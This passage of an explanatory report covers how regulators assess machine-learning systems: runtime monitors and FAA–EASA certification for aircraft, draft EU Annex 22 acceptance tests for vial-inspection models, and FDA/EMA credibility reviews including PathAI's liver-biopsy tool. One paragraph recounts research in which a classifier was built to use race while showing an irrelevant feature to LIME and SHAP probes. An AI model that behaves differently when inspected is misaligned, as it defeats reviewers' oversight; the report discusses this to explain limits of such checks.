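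Some monitors check the input instead, and reject images that are unlike the training data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* includes this method in its analysis of visual traffic detection. The method should help with a dirty lens or a scene the designers never expected. It may not help with the traffic cone, since a clear daytime photograph of an airfield can resemble the training data even when the network's answer is wrong.

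Missed aircraft are even harder to catch, because the network produces no output to check. A monitor could pick up the radio signals that most aircraft send out, but some gliders and light aircraft have no transmitter, and those are the ones a pilot most needs the camera to detect.

The monitor must also act in time. If two aircraft approach each other at 200 metres per second and the backup needs 20 seconds to steer clear, the monitor has to detect the network's failure while they are at least 4 kilometres apart. If it detects the failure at 3 kilometres, the aircraft may still collide even if the switch to the backup works as designed.

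Industry has not settled how widely the method applies. A project at AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, included among its basic certification questions whether such monitors can work for all machine-learning applications. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examined runtime assurance along with other methods and concluded that assurance and certification still need significant advances before AI can go into safety-critical systems. Monitors seem most useful where a simple rule separates safe outputs from dangerous ones, such as a limit on how steeply an aircraft may bank.

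### The FAA's case and EASA's

The FAA's best argument is that a sound process can still produce a bad network, because repeated training runs can differ in quality. And a proof that the three-unit network is correct between –10 and 8.2 metres holds regardless of who trained it or on what data. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, also argues on grounds of fairness that systems that do the same job should meet the same safety requirements, whether or not they use AI.

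EASA can reply that a test score means little without knowledge of the development process. A regulator cannot tell from a network's weights whether some test images were also in the training data, or whether the developer left out images of snow. Tests also cannot reach the billion-hour target, which is why both agencies already rely heavily on process evidence for conventional software. If the FAA accepts that evidence for a hand-written autopilot, it needs a good reason to rely on such evidence less for a trained one.

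Evidence about the trained network itself is needed partly because a reviewer can read conventional requirements and code, whereas the record of a training run shows that the developer followed the plan but not what the network learned.

In practice the two positions overlap. One of the FAA's six characteristics, data completeness, is a property of the data rather than the network, and Collins had to describe its training procedure. EASA also requires tests of the finished network. The difference matters most for perception, where EASA has the stronger case. Evidence about the network itself could be nearly sufficient for a small network that replaces a calculation, because engineers can compare it with the original calculation or prove its properties. But when a network looks for runways in camera images, the test images have to substitute for a specification, so it matters a great deal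 where they came from.

The agencies also disagree about when to write rules. The FAA's method ties the rules to real projects, but other companies learn little from an agreement whose details stay between the FAA and one applicant. The roadmap concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. EASA's objectives are public, so developers can plan for them, but EASA wrote many of them before anyone had taken a product through the whole process.

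Manufacturers mostly want the agencies to agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that certifying everything twice could cost so much that companies give up on machine learning. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the safety agreement between the United States and the EU, under which each side can accept the other's findings. In July 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

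## Acceptance testing of models in medicine factories

A medicine factory can test a trained model under better conditions than a carmaker or an aircraft maker. The camera, the lighting and the product change little from day to day, and staff can make defective vials on purpose. Draft Annex 22, the proposed European rules for such models, relies mainly on a test the factory runs before using the model. The draft sets detailed requirements for the test data and almost none for the training data, whereas EASA wants evidence about both.

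### How a factory validates a computer system

The current version of Annex 11 of the European GMP rules, from 2011, requires a factory to validate each computer application. The American rules require factories to check automatic equipment under a written programme and to check that a computer's inputs and outputs are accurate. Neither set of rules explains in much detail how to do this, so firms commonly follow GAMP 5, a guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE).

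Under GAMP, the amount of testing depends partly on how unusual the software is. A factory that uses a standard product unmodified can rely on the supplier's tests and the experience of other customers. A program used in only one factory needs the most testing, because nobody else has used it.

Take a conventional version of the vial-inspection camera. Engineers turn the requirement to reject visible particles into a setting such as "reject if more than 40 dark pixels appear in the liquid". Testing traditionally has three stages:

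1. Installation qualification checks that the right camera, lights and software version are in place.
2. Operational qualification checks each function across its range. Images with 39 and 40 dark pixels should pass, and one with 41 should not.
3. Performance qualification checks that the system does its job in normal production, with some known defective vials mixed in.

A trained model has no 40-pixel rule, so the second stage has no boundary to test. The supplier's evidence is also weaker. Hundreds of factories may use the same software to run their networks, but if the weights were trained on one factory's images, no other customer has tested them. The factory therefore has to rely mostly on the third stage, where a production run with only a few defective vials gives little evidence of how often the model will miss one. Draft Annex 22 largely specifies how to do that stage properly.

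### Intended use and subgroups

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicine inspectorates, released the six-page draft of *Annex 22* for comment in July 2025. The draft covers models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Clause 2 makes the factory responsible for reviewing the training and testing documents, even if a supplier trained and tested the model.

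Clause 3 requires an expert in the process to take responsibility for a description of the model's purpose and expected inputs, including rare ones. For the vial camera, these might include amber glass, low fills, and air bubbles, which look like particles but are harmless. The factory then divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by defect type, production site or machine.

A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why subgroups matter. A drug company had a tool that rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved process. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Its ratings depended on words such as "sterile", which were missing from the packaging site's deviations, so it rated all of them medium or low, although some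 deserved a high rating. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the company noticed the problem only when it compared several months of ratings by site. A test with "site" as a subgroup would have made that comparison before the tool went into use.

### What the test measures

Clause 4 requires the factory to choose its performance measures and acceptance criteria before testing starts. One suggested measure is a confusion matrix, which counts each kind of right and wrong answer. Here is one for an invented test of the vial camera.

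| | Model rejects | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **473 defective vials** | 472 | 1 |
| **2,000 good vials** | 30 | 1,970 |

The model catches 99.8 per cent of the defective vials (its sensitivity) and accepts 98.5 per cent of the good ones (its specificity). The draft also mentions accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, and precision, the share of rejected vials that are defective. In this test they are 98.7 and 94 per cent, but both depend on the mix of good and defective vials. If one vial in 1,000 is defective in production, precision falls to about 6 per cent, because the model wrongly rejects about 15 good vials for every defective one it catches. At that defect rate, a model that accepted every vial would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would catch no defects.

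The factory therefore needs separate limits for missed defects and for wrongly rejected vials. Rejecting good vials matters commercially. According to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, conventional inspection software often rejects a significant number of good vials, and deep learning can reduce that number.

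### How many defective vials the test needs

Clause 5 requires enough test data to calculate each measure with "adequate statistical confidence" in every subgroup, but gives no figures. By the zero-failure formula, the camera must inspect 299 defective vials without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. If the plan allows one miss, the test needs 473 defective vials, so the model in the table just passes.

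The factory has to choose between these plans before testing. If it starts with 299 vials and adds another 174 only when the model misses one, a model with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, up from 5 per cent. Clause 7 guards against this by requiring an approved test plan and an explanation of any departure from it.

Suppose there are five types of defect: cracks, glass particles, fibres, low fills and damaged seals. If the factory spread 299 vials evenly over them, a perfect score would show only that the model misses fewer than about 5 per cent of each type. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent for every type, the factory needs 299 defective vials of each type (1,495 in total) with no misses, or 473 of each type (2,365 in total) with at most one miss per type.

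The larger test can be worth the extra work because it is less likely to reject a good model. A model whose true miss rate is one in 1,000 for each type of defective vial, a tenth of the rate allowed, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all five of the smaller tests, but about a 65 per cent chance of passing all five of the larger ones.

Collecting enough defective vials can be harder than running the test. If glass particles turn up in one vial in 100,000, the factory would have to inspect about 30 million vials to find 299 with particles. Factories therefore make defective vials deliberately, for instance by adding particles of known size. The factory then knows for certain which vials are defective, but these defects may be easier to spot than real ones, so it also needs to show that the two look alike in the camera's images.

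### When nobody has measured the inspectors

Under clause 4.3, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If people inspected the vials before, the factory has to know how many defects they missed. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that most firms have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

A factory that guesses how many defective vials its inspectors miss may accept a model that is worse than they are or reject one that is better. Suppose it assumes that they miss 5 per cent and installs a model that misses 4 per cent. If the inspectors really missed 2 per cent, twice as many defective vials now reach patients. If they missed 20 per cent and the factory insists on a model that misses no more than 1 per cent, it may reject one that would have removed most of the risk.

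A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often inspectors miss defects. If they miss 4 of 50 known defective vials, their true miss rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 per cent. If they miss 80 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 6 to 10 per cent. The factory should also hide the defective vials in normal production, since inspectors may look harder when they know it is a test.

Makers of injectable drugs are better placed than most manufacturers to compare a model's performance with people's. Since the 1980s, many have used a method that Julius Knapp developed, in which several inspectors examine each test vial many times to measure how often they reject it. A machine must then reject the clearly bad vials at least as often as the inspectors did. A factory is less likely to have measured how well people do paperwork, such as rating deviations.

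Industry accepts the principle with reservations. IFPMA wants people and AI to meet the same standard, which requires measuring people's performance too. ISPE (2025), in its comments on the draft, argued that a model may change the process too much for a direct comparison. For example, a camera that inspects every vial might replace a laboratory test on a small sample. The factory could still compare how many defective vials leave the building with each method, but it would need data on both.

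### Labels, and keeping the test separate

If inspectors miss 8 per cent of defects, they will also mislabel some test vials. When the model misses the same faint particle as the person who labelled the vial "good", the test counts its answer as correct. Clause 5 therefore calls for labels of very high quality, which the factory might get from several experts or from laboratory tests. The Danish Medicines Agency also asks, in a list of questions about such models, whether a second person or a laboratory has verified the labels.

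The draft discourages test data made with generative AI. This is stricter than EASA's position, which accepts synthetic images to supplement real ones.

Clause 6 requires the test data to be kept from the people who train the model. Access controls must protect the data, a log must record who opened them, and no copies may exist elsewhere. Normally, nobody who has seen the test data may help train the same model. If a firm is too small to divide its staff this way, someone who has seen the data may work on the training only alongside a colleague who has not. The separation also applies to physical objects, because a model trained on photographs of a cracked vial may recognise that particular crack in new photographs used for testing.

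ISPE supported the principle of independence but said the detailed instructions would be very hard to apply. It wanted the clause's opening paragraph cut to one sentence. But in a separate comment it kept the ban on developers seeing the test data, so the disagreement is mostly about how much detail belongs in a binding text.

### Whether a test set wears out

If a model fails the test, the factory will usually retrain it and try again. The draft requires the factory to record how often it has used each set of test data, but does not limit how often it may reuse the data.

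A team that tests enough models can eventually get one through by luck. Suppose each model misses exactly 1 per cent of defective vials, and so has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-vial test. With ten attempts, each on fresh vials, the chance that at least one model passes is 40 per cent. If the team reuses the same vials, it can also add vials like the missed ones to the training data until a model passes. That model can still be just as poor as before at detecting defects that are not in the test set.

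Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). They generated data with random labels, so no model could do better than 50 per cent on new examples. They still obtained a test score above 60 per cent by using the test data to help choose the model's inputs.

Fitting models to a reused test set seems to be a milder problem in practice, at least when the test set is large. For years, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a public photograph collection. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images by the same method, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, the models that scored best on the old images also scored best on the new ones. If the developers had merely fitted their models to the old test, the ranking should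 have changed. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

This is only limited reassurance for a factory, because a few hundred defective vials are much easier to overfit than 50,000 photographs. The drop in accuracy also matters for the first test, before any reuse. Two sets of images collected in nearly the same way gave quite different scores, so a model could pass or fail depending on how the factory chose its vials. Fresh vials from several batches and months would help with both problems.

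### Whether heat maps show what a model relies on

A model can pass the test by relying on irrelevant features of the images. If staff photographed all the cracked vials on one afternoon, the model may have learned to recognise that afternoon's lighting. Clause 8 therefore requires the system to record which features of the test images contributed to each decision, and someone to review whether those features are relevant. The draft suggests heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, and the methods LIME and SHAP.

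LIME alters an input many times, for example by hiding patches of an image, and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the features. Suppose the camera's reject score is 10 for a clean vial, 30 if there is a dark speck, 50 if there is a reflection and 90 if there are both. The speck adds 20 points on its own and 40 when there is also a reflection, so SHAP assigns it the average, 30. The reflection gets 50 by the same method. This should worry a reviewer, because the reflection comes from the lamp and has nothing to do with the drug.

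LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, showed in 2016 that such explanations can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 students who saw its answers, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of the images it had used, only 3 did. (The Danish agency's questions use the same two animals as an example of challenging test data.)

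Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. Some kinds of heat map hardly changed, even after the network could no longer recognise anything, so they can't have shown what it had learned. Other kinds passed this check. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that used race to judge real people but switched to an irrelevant feature for the artificial inputs the two methods generate. The explanations often hid its reliance on race. The trick works because LIME and SHAP test a model on inputs it would never receive in production, so their explanations could also mislead a factory that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

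The most relevant result for vials comes from a 2022 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, who trained models to rely on misleading clues. Explanations of the models were poor at revealing a clue that the reviewer did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Some explanation methods also pointed to misleading clues that the model was not using.

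A clean heat map is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, though a strange one is a good reason to investigate. If engineers suspect that lighting is affecting the model's decisions, they can photograph the same vials under different lamps and count how many decisions change. IFPMA argues that in manufacturing it may be enough to understand what an output means in its context, without knowing why the model produced it. That seems reasonable for a thoroughly tested vial camera, provided the testing includes the conditions that might mislead the model.

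### The "undecided" answer

Under Clause 9, the system should log a confidence score for each decision where applicable. If the score is very low, the factory should consider letting the model output "undecided", and a person could then inspect the vial.

The model's confidence scores need checking too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks are often overconfident, so a model might be right only 80 per cent of the time when its confidence score is 95 per cent. A defect unlike anything in the training data can also get a high score.

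The draft does not specify how to count undecided vials, and the choice can change the result. A model could avoid nearly every miss by sending all the difficult vials to human inspectors. Suppose it marks 10 per cent of the defective vials as undecided, and inspectors miss 8 per cent of those. That is 0.8 per cent of all the defective vials, so the model itself can miss only another 0.2 per cent before the line as a whole exceeds a limit of 1 per cent. The threshold also affects the inspectors' workload. On a line that fills 100,000 vials a day, an undecided rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 extra inspections a day.

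### Models that the draft excludes

The draft covers only frozen ("static") models with deterministic output. It states that other models and generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Factories may use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

A test before use shows how a model behaved at that time, but a model that keeps learning may soon behave differently. Drapeau describes validation as a claim that the system running tomorrow is close enough to the one tested yesterday. The requirement for deterministic output is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input also repeats its mistakes. The requirement allows ordinary classifiers that report probabilities. For example, a camera is deterministic if it reports the same 87 per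 cent chance that a vial is cracked whenever it sees the same image. The draft excludes language models by name, even if engineers remove the randomness from their answers.

ISPE objected that the draft never defines "direct" impact, although the exclusion depends on it. Suppose a language model summarises past deviations for an investigator, who then decides whether to release a batch. The model's influence is indirect in one sense, but if the summary leaves out the one relevant deviation, the investigator may release a bad batch. ISPE also argued that risk comes in degrees, and pointed to international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on quality.

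### The case for and against generative AI

The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented the new annex as a way to support innovation. Much of the industry thought it would hinder innovation. IFPMA called the text very prescriptive and restrictive, and warned that other countries might adopt it through PIC/S. *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024), from the European drug makers' association EFPIA, had already argued that existing GMP methods for assessing risk could handle AI.

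Supporters also point out that factories already control things that vary. Tests of a drug's potency on living cells give slightly different results each time, and so does work done by people. Factories manage this variation by setting limits, training staff and monitoring results, and could treat a language model similarly.

Drapeau, who is sympathetic to that comparison, identifies four of the draft's controls that are hard to apply to a language model from an outside supplier:

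- The factory can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- When someone asks the model to explain an answer, it produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.
- The probability of each word is not the probability that the statement is true, so the model may not flag a false answer as undecided.
- The supplier may change the model without the factory noticing.

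A factory could overcome the first and last of these by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and testing it on deviation reports that staff wrote after the model's release. The other two are harder to solve, and so is a problem with the test itself. A confusion matrix works when there are two possible answers, but a ten-page production record can be wrong in thousands of ways, and listing them all beforehand may be impossible.

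This suggests that the type of output matters more than the type of model. If a language model that accepts images only sorts vials into "accept" and "reject", the factory can test it on the same 1,495 vials as any other classifier, and it would be odd to ban the model if it passed. The case for excluding a model that writes master production records is much stronger, because no comparable test exists. ISPE proposed measures such as relevance and coherence for generated text, but a relevant, coherent record can still contain the wrong dose.

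### The workshop and the present status

The draft, written under the lead of inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), had drawn about 1,300 comments by February 2026 (EMA, 2026). A major theme was that the rules should not prohibit technologies by type, according to a conference report by Paris (2026), *European GMP Regulations*. Many commenters also asked for a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, discussed the comments in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. He said the drafters had to decide whether the text could focus on how a model affects patients and products instead of whether it is deterministic.

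At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how far "guardrails", separate controls that block or flag bad outputs, can contain errors such as fabricated data. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, also lists the question of whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to AI whatever the safeguards. For example, a guardrail that compares every dose in a document with the approved value could catch a misplaced decimal point but would not detect a missing production step.

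EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics on the open day. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private the next day, and EMA expected a report to follow. The workshop did not change the draft, so the published proposal still excludes generative AI.

In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the inspectors' target for sending a final text to the European Commission. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. Until a final version takes effect, a European factory that installs a camera that inspects vials using a trained model has to validate it under the 2011 version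 of Annex 11, which has no rules specific to AI.

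## AI-generated evidence in drug applications

A drug company can also use a model to produce evidence about a drug, for instance by having it score images of patients' livers before and after treatment. The company does not sell this model, and most patients who later take the drug never encounter it. Its errors can still harm patients, because they may lead a regulator to approve a drug that does not work or refuse one that does. The regulator must therefore judge whether the model's output is reliable enough for the particular question it is used to answer.

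The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out a method for assessing the credibility of AI models used to produce evidence for drug applications. The agency defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. The context of use is the specific question the model helps to answer and the role its output plays in the answer.

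The draft covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Such models might replace some animal studies, predict how the body processes a drug, or sort reports of side effects. The draft excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting an application. Pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* notes that discovery comes well before any regulatory decision. If a model proposes a useless molecule, later tests and trials should show that, and the company bears most of the cost.

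The guidance still appears to be a draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as one in February, and at the end of June the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed only the January 2025 version.

### The seven steps

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. Steps 4 to 7 continue the example with invented figures.

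1. The company states the question of interest: which participants do not need to stay in hospital?
2. It defines the context of use. The model predicts each person's risk from laboratory values and other measurements taken before the dose, and nothing else determines who goes home.
3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. The influence is high because the model decides alone. The consequence is high because someone could have the reaction far from help. The model risk is therefore high.
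4. It writes a plan for testing the model, preferably after talking to the FDA. In this plan, the acceptance criterion is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people sent home will have the reaction.
5. It carries out the plan. Records from a trial that the developers had not used include 300 people whom the model rates as low-risk, none of whom had the reaction.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan. By the zero-failure formula, 300 people show only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, ten times the limit.
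7. The company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for this use. On this evidence it is not.

The FDA lists five options for a company whose model falls short. The company can add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence. It can test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling method. Otherwise it has to give up or revise the context of use.

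Testing alone would require about 3,000 low-risk participants, more than many drug trials enrol. Other evidence may be easier to get. For example, a blood test a few hours after the dose might catch nine in ten reactions before they become dangerous. If it worked equally well on the people the model misclassified, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of those sent home would have an undetected reaction. A reaction at home would be no less dangerous, but the decision to send someone home would no longer depend on the model alone.

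The FDA uses the same method to rate its other example, a camera system that checks how full each vial is. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The sample is good protection against a badly filled batch, but these ratings seem too low if the model makes only occasional mistakes. If one released vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has only a 2 per cent chance of including one.

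How much evidence the FDA wants depends on the model risk. It may want very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk one it may ask for the model's design, the origin of its data, the training settings and more. The company might take its test data from a different trial or hospital system to keep them independent of the training data. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

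### Why pathologists disagree about liver biopsies

PathAI, a company in Boston, developed the first AI tool that both the EMA and the FDA formally accepted for use in drug trials. The tool scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It was originally called AIM-NASH, after the disease's former name, and is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist.

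A pathologist in a MASH trial gives each biopsy four scores:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Steatosis (fat in the liver cells) | 0–3 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0–3 |
| Ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0–4, where 4 is cirrhosis |

The first three add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Trials commonly admit patients who score at least 4, with at least one point for each of the three. They often count a treatment as successful if fibrosis falls by at least one stage and the disease does not otherwise get worse.

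Many biopsies are borderline, and specialists disagree about them even after training. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a study in which three pathologists examined the same 160 small areas of tissue. The three found ballooned cells in 44, 58 and 69 per cent of the areas. One pathologist counted one group of cells as ballooned when the other two and the model did not. On whole slides, pairs of pathologists agreed on the fibrosis stage about 62 per cent of the time and on the inflammation score 45 per cent of the time.

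Misreadings can hide a drug's effect even if they favour neither group. Suppose fibrosis really improves in 30 per cent of treated patients and 15 per cent of those on placebo. If readers miss a fifth of the real improvements and report an improvement in a fifth of the other patients, the trial will show improvement in 38 per cent of the treated group and 29 per cent of the placebo group. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9, and the company would need between three and four times as many patients to detect it.

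### How the tool works and how PathAI tested it

AIM-NASH works in two stages. First, image networks trained on about 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists mark the fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue on each slide. Other networks, trained on ten pathologists' scores, then turn these maps into scores. During training, this second set of networks also estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, which the finished tool leaves out.

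PathAI measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on 70 per cent of slides and would agree on 40 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.7 – 0.4) / (1 – 0.4) = 0.5. PathAI used a weighted version, which counts a difference of one grade as a smaller disagreement than a difference of two.

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. PathAI then compared these reference scores with those of eight pathologists working unaided and six using the tool. The tool would pass if its users' agreement with the reference scores was at most slightly lower than that of the unaided pathologists. For each feature, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in kappa, a measure of agreement, had to stay above –0.1.

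| Feature | Kappa with the tool | Kappa without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (–0.026 to 0.038) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (–0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool passed on all four features and clearly improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists differ most. It made almost no difference to agreement on fibrosis, which limits its value. In a 2015 study that the EMA cites, Angulo and colleagues found that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with patients' long-term outcomes.

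The EMA also questioned the comparison with individual readers, because trials often rely on a panel of pathologists and the tool is meant to let one pathologist replace the panel. PathAI therefore also compared the tool with the combined scores of several unaided readers. The tool stayed within the margin but did slightly worse than the panel on the raw figures. PathAI (2025) nevertheless advertises it as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists".

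PathAI's claim that the algorithm is "100% repeatable" also needs qualifying. The algorithm gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times, as a frozen model should. But when technicians scanned the same glass slides on three different days, the scores matched only 93 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the feature. Across three sites, operators and scanners, they matched 85 to 91 per cent of the time. PathAI had hoped to show that agreement between sites was above 85 per cent, but did so only for ballooning. Even so, pathologists agree with each other far less often than the algorithm's scores matched between sites.

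The evidence is weakest for early fibrosis. Fewer than 1 per cent of the biopsies in the main study, and few of the training images, showed no fibrosis. When PathAI checked how well readers separated stages 0 and 1 from the rest, kappa was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it. The interval for the difference extended to –0.129, beyond the margin, although this was a secondary measure. With the tool, readers correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients at stages 2 and 3, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. Many trials are meant to enrol patients at those two stages, so using the tool may admit some whose disease is too mild or too advanced. The EMA thought it debatable whether this change in accuracy was due to chance or a real property of the tool.

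### What the EMA and the FDA accepted

In February 2025, the EMA's committee for human medicines adopted an opinion accepting AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, for choosing patients and for measuring results that depend on biopsies. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other disease, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The opinion applies only to the locked version of the tool and to slides from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. It does not cover using the tool to establish that a patient has developed cirrhosis when that is the trial's final outcome.

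Under the proposed procedure, a pathologist must accept the tool's score even if their own differs by one point. Only a difference of two points sends the slide to a second pathologist. One-point differences occurred in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, and two-point differences in fewer than 2 per cent. Yet a one-stage change in fibrosis can determine whether a patient counts as a success. The EMA accepted the rule because it reduces individual bias, but advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides scored by the tool and slides scored by pathologists.

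The FDA accepted the tool on 8 December 2025, nearly six years after PathAI first met the agency about it. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the American context of use also covers enrolment and biopsy results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, specifically for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on an early sign reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The pathologist remains fully responsible for the final reading. The FDA (2025) described agreement with the experts as "similar" with and without the tool, and did not mention the improvements on inflammation and ballooning.

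Any company can now use the tool in this way, as Reuters reported. PathAI says companies do not have to resubmit the evidence about the tool with each drug, and that the FDA will not review it again. In Europe, the committee can likewise accept the tool's results as scientifically valid in future applications, according to the VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*, but each application must document any changes to the tool. PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients, although the headline of the EMA's announcement uses the word "diagnose".

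### Rereading finished trials

PathAI also applied the tool to biopsies from finished trials, at first without a pathologist's review. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool's readings showed a statistically significant benefit where the original readings had not. In a trial of semaglutide, the tool's readings showed a clearer link between dose and response, but the lower doses looked less effective than in the original readings. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the tool's readings showed a two-point fall in the activity score in 41 per cent of treated patients and 19 per cent of those on placebo, while the central pathologist's showed one in 56 and 26 per cent. Because the changes went in both directions, the EMA saw no sign of systematic bias.

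PathAI has since gone further, claiming that WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of semaglutide combined with two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis, would have succeeded if its design had included the tool from the start. The trial missed its main target for fibrosis when pathologists read the biopsies unaided, but met it when they used the tool.

That may be true, since random misreadings can hide a real effect. But a company that rereads enough failed trials will also find some successes by chance. Among twenty trials of useless drugs, about one would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The biopsies also can't show which reading was right. A new trial whose plan specifies the tool before anyone sees the results would be much better evidence, and both agencies now allow such trials.

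### Where the two agencies differ

The EMA set out its general position in a reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle, which it adopted in September 2024. The paper covers each stage of a medicine's life, from discovery to monitoring after approval. It uses two ideas close to the FDA's model risk: "high patient risk", when a model affects patients' safety, and "high regulatory impact", when it substantially affects a regulator's decision.

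Unlike the FDA's draft, the EMA's paper covers drug discovery. The EMA considers the risk there usually low, but if a company later uses discovery results as evidence in its application, the model behind them must meet the standards for laboratory and animal research. The EMA is also stricter about large trials meant to prove that a drug works. A model may not keep learning during such a trial, and the company must lock it before opening the data. The FDA's draft contains no such ban, although the agency notes that it typically assesses locked data and output from a single point in time.

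In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development. These include defining a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, keeping good records of data, and managing the model throughout its life. The principles are short and general, so a company could follow all ten and still have to prepare different evidence for each agency.

### Judging models without a common threshold

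Davies sees the FDA's draft as a move from broad encouragement of AI towards more explicit expectations. The FDA says acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models but sets no minimum accuracy. Each company proposes a figure in its plan, and the agency responds to it.

AIM-NASH shows why a single threshold would work poorly. If regulators required a kappa of at least 0.6 for every measurement in a trial, the tool would fail on inflammation and ballooning, and unaided pathologists would fail by a wider margin. A sensible requirement depends on how well the existing method works. Kappa would also be the wrong measure for predicting who might have a dangerous reaction.

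But the tool's results also show that whether it beats pathologists can depend on how the pathologists in each study score. In an earlier study of about 600 biopsies, the algorithm's kappa for inflammation was 0.412 and the unaided pathologists' was 0.402, so PathAI could claim only that the tool was not much worse. In the main study, the tool's kappa was almost the same, at 0.419, but the pathologists' fell to 0.297, and the tool counted as "superior". PathAI attributed the fall to a larger and more varied set of biopsies. Published figures for agreement between pathologists on fibrosis range from 0.48 to 0.84, and the EMA concluded that comparisons with published figures give only a rough orientation.

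If every tool and every panel of pathologists read the same set of biopsy slides for a given use, their results could be compared without imposing one pass mark on every model. Each set would need enough biopsies with early fibrosis. Regulators would have to withhold the slides from developers and replace them regularly to prevent overfitting.

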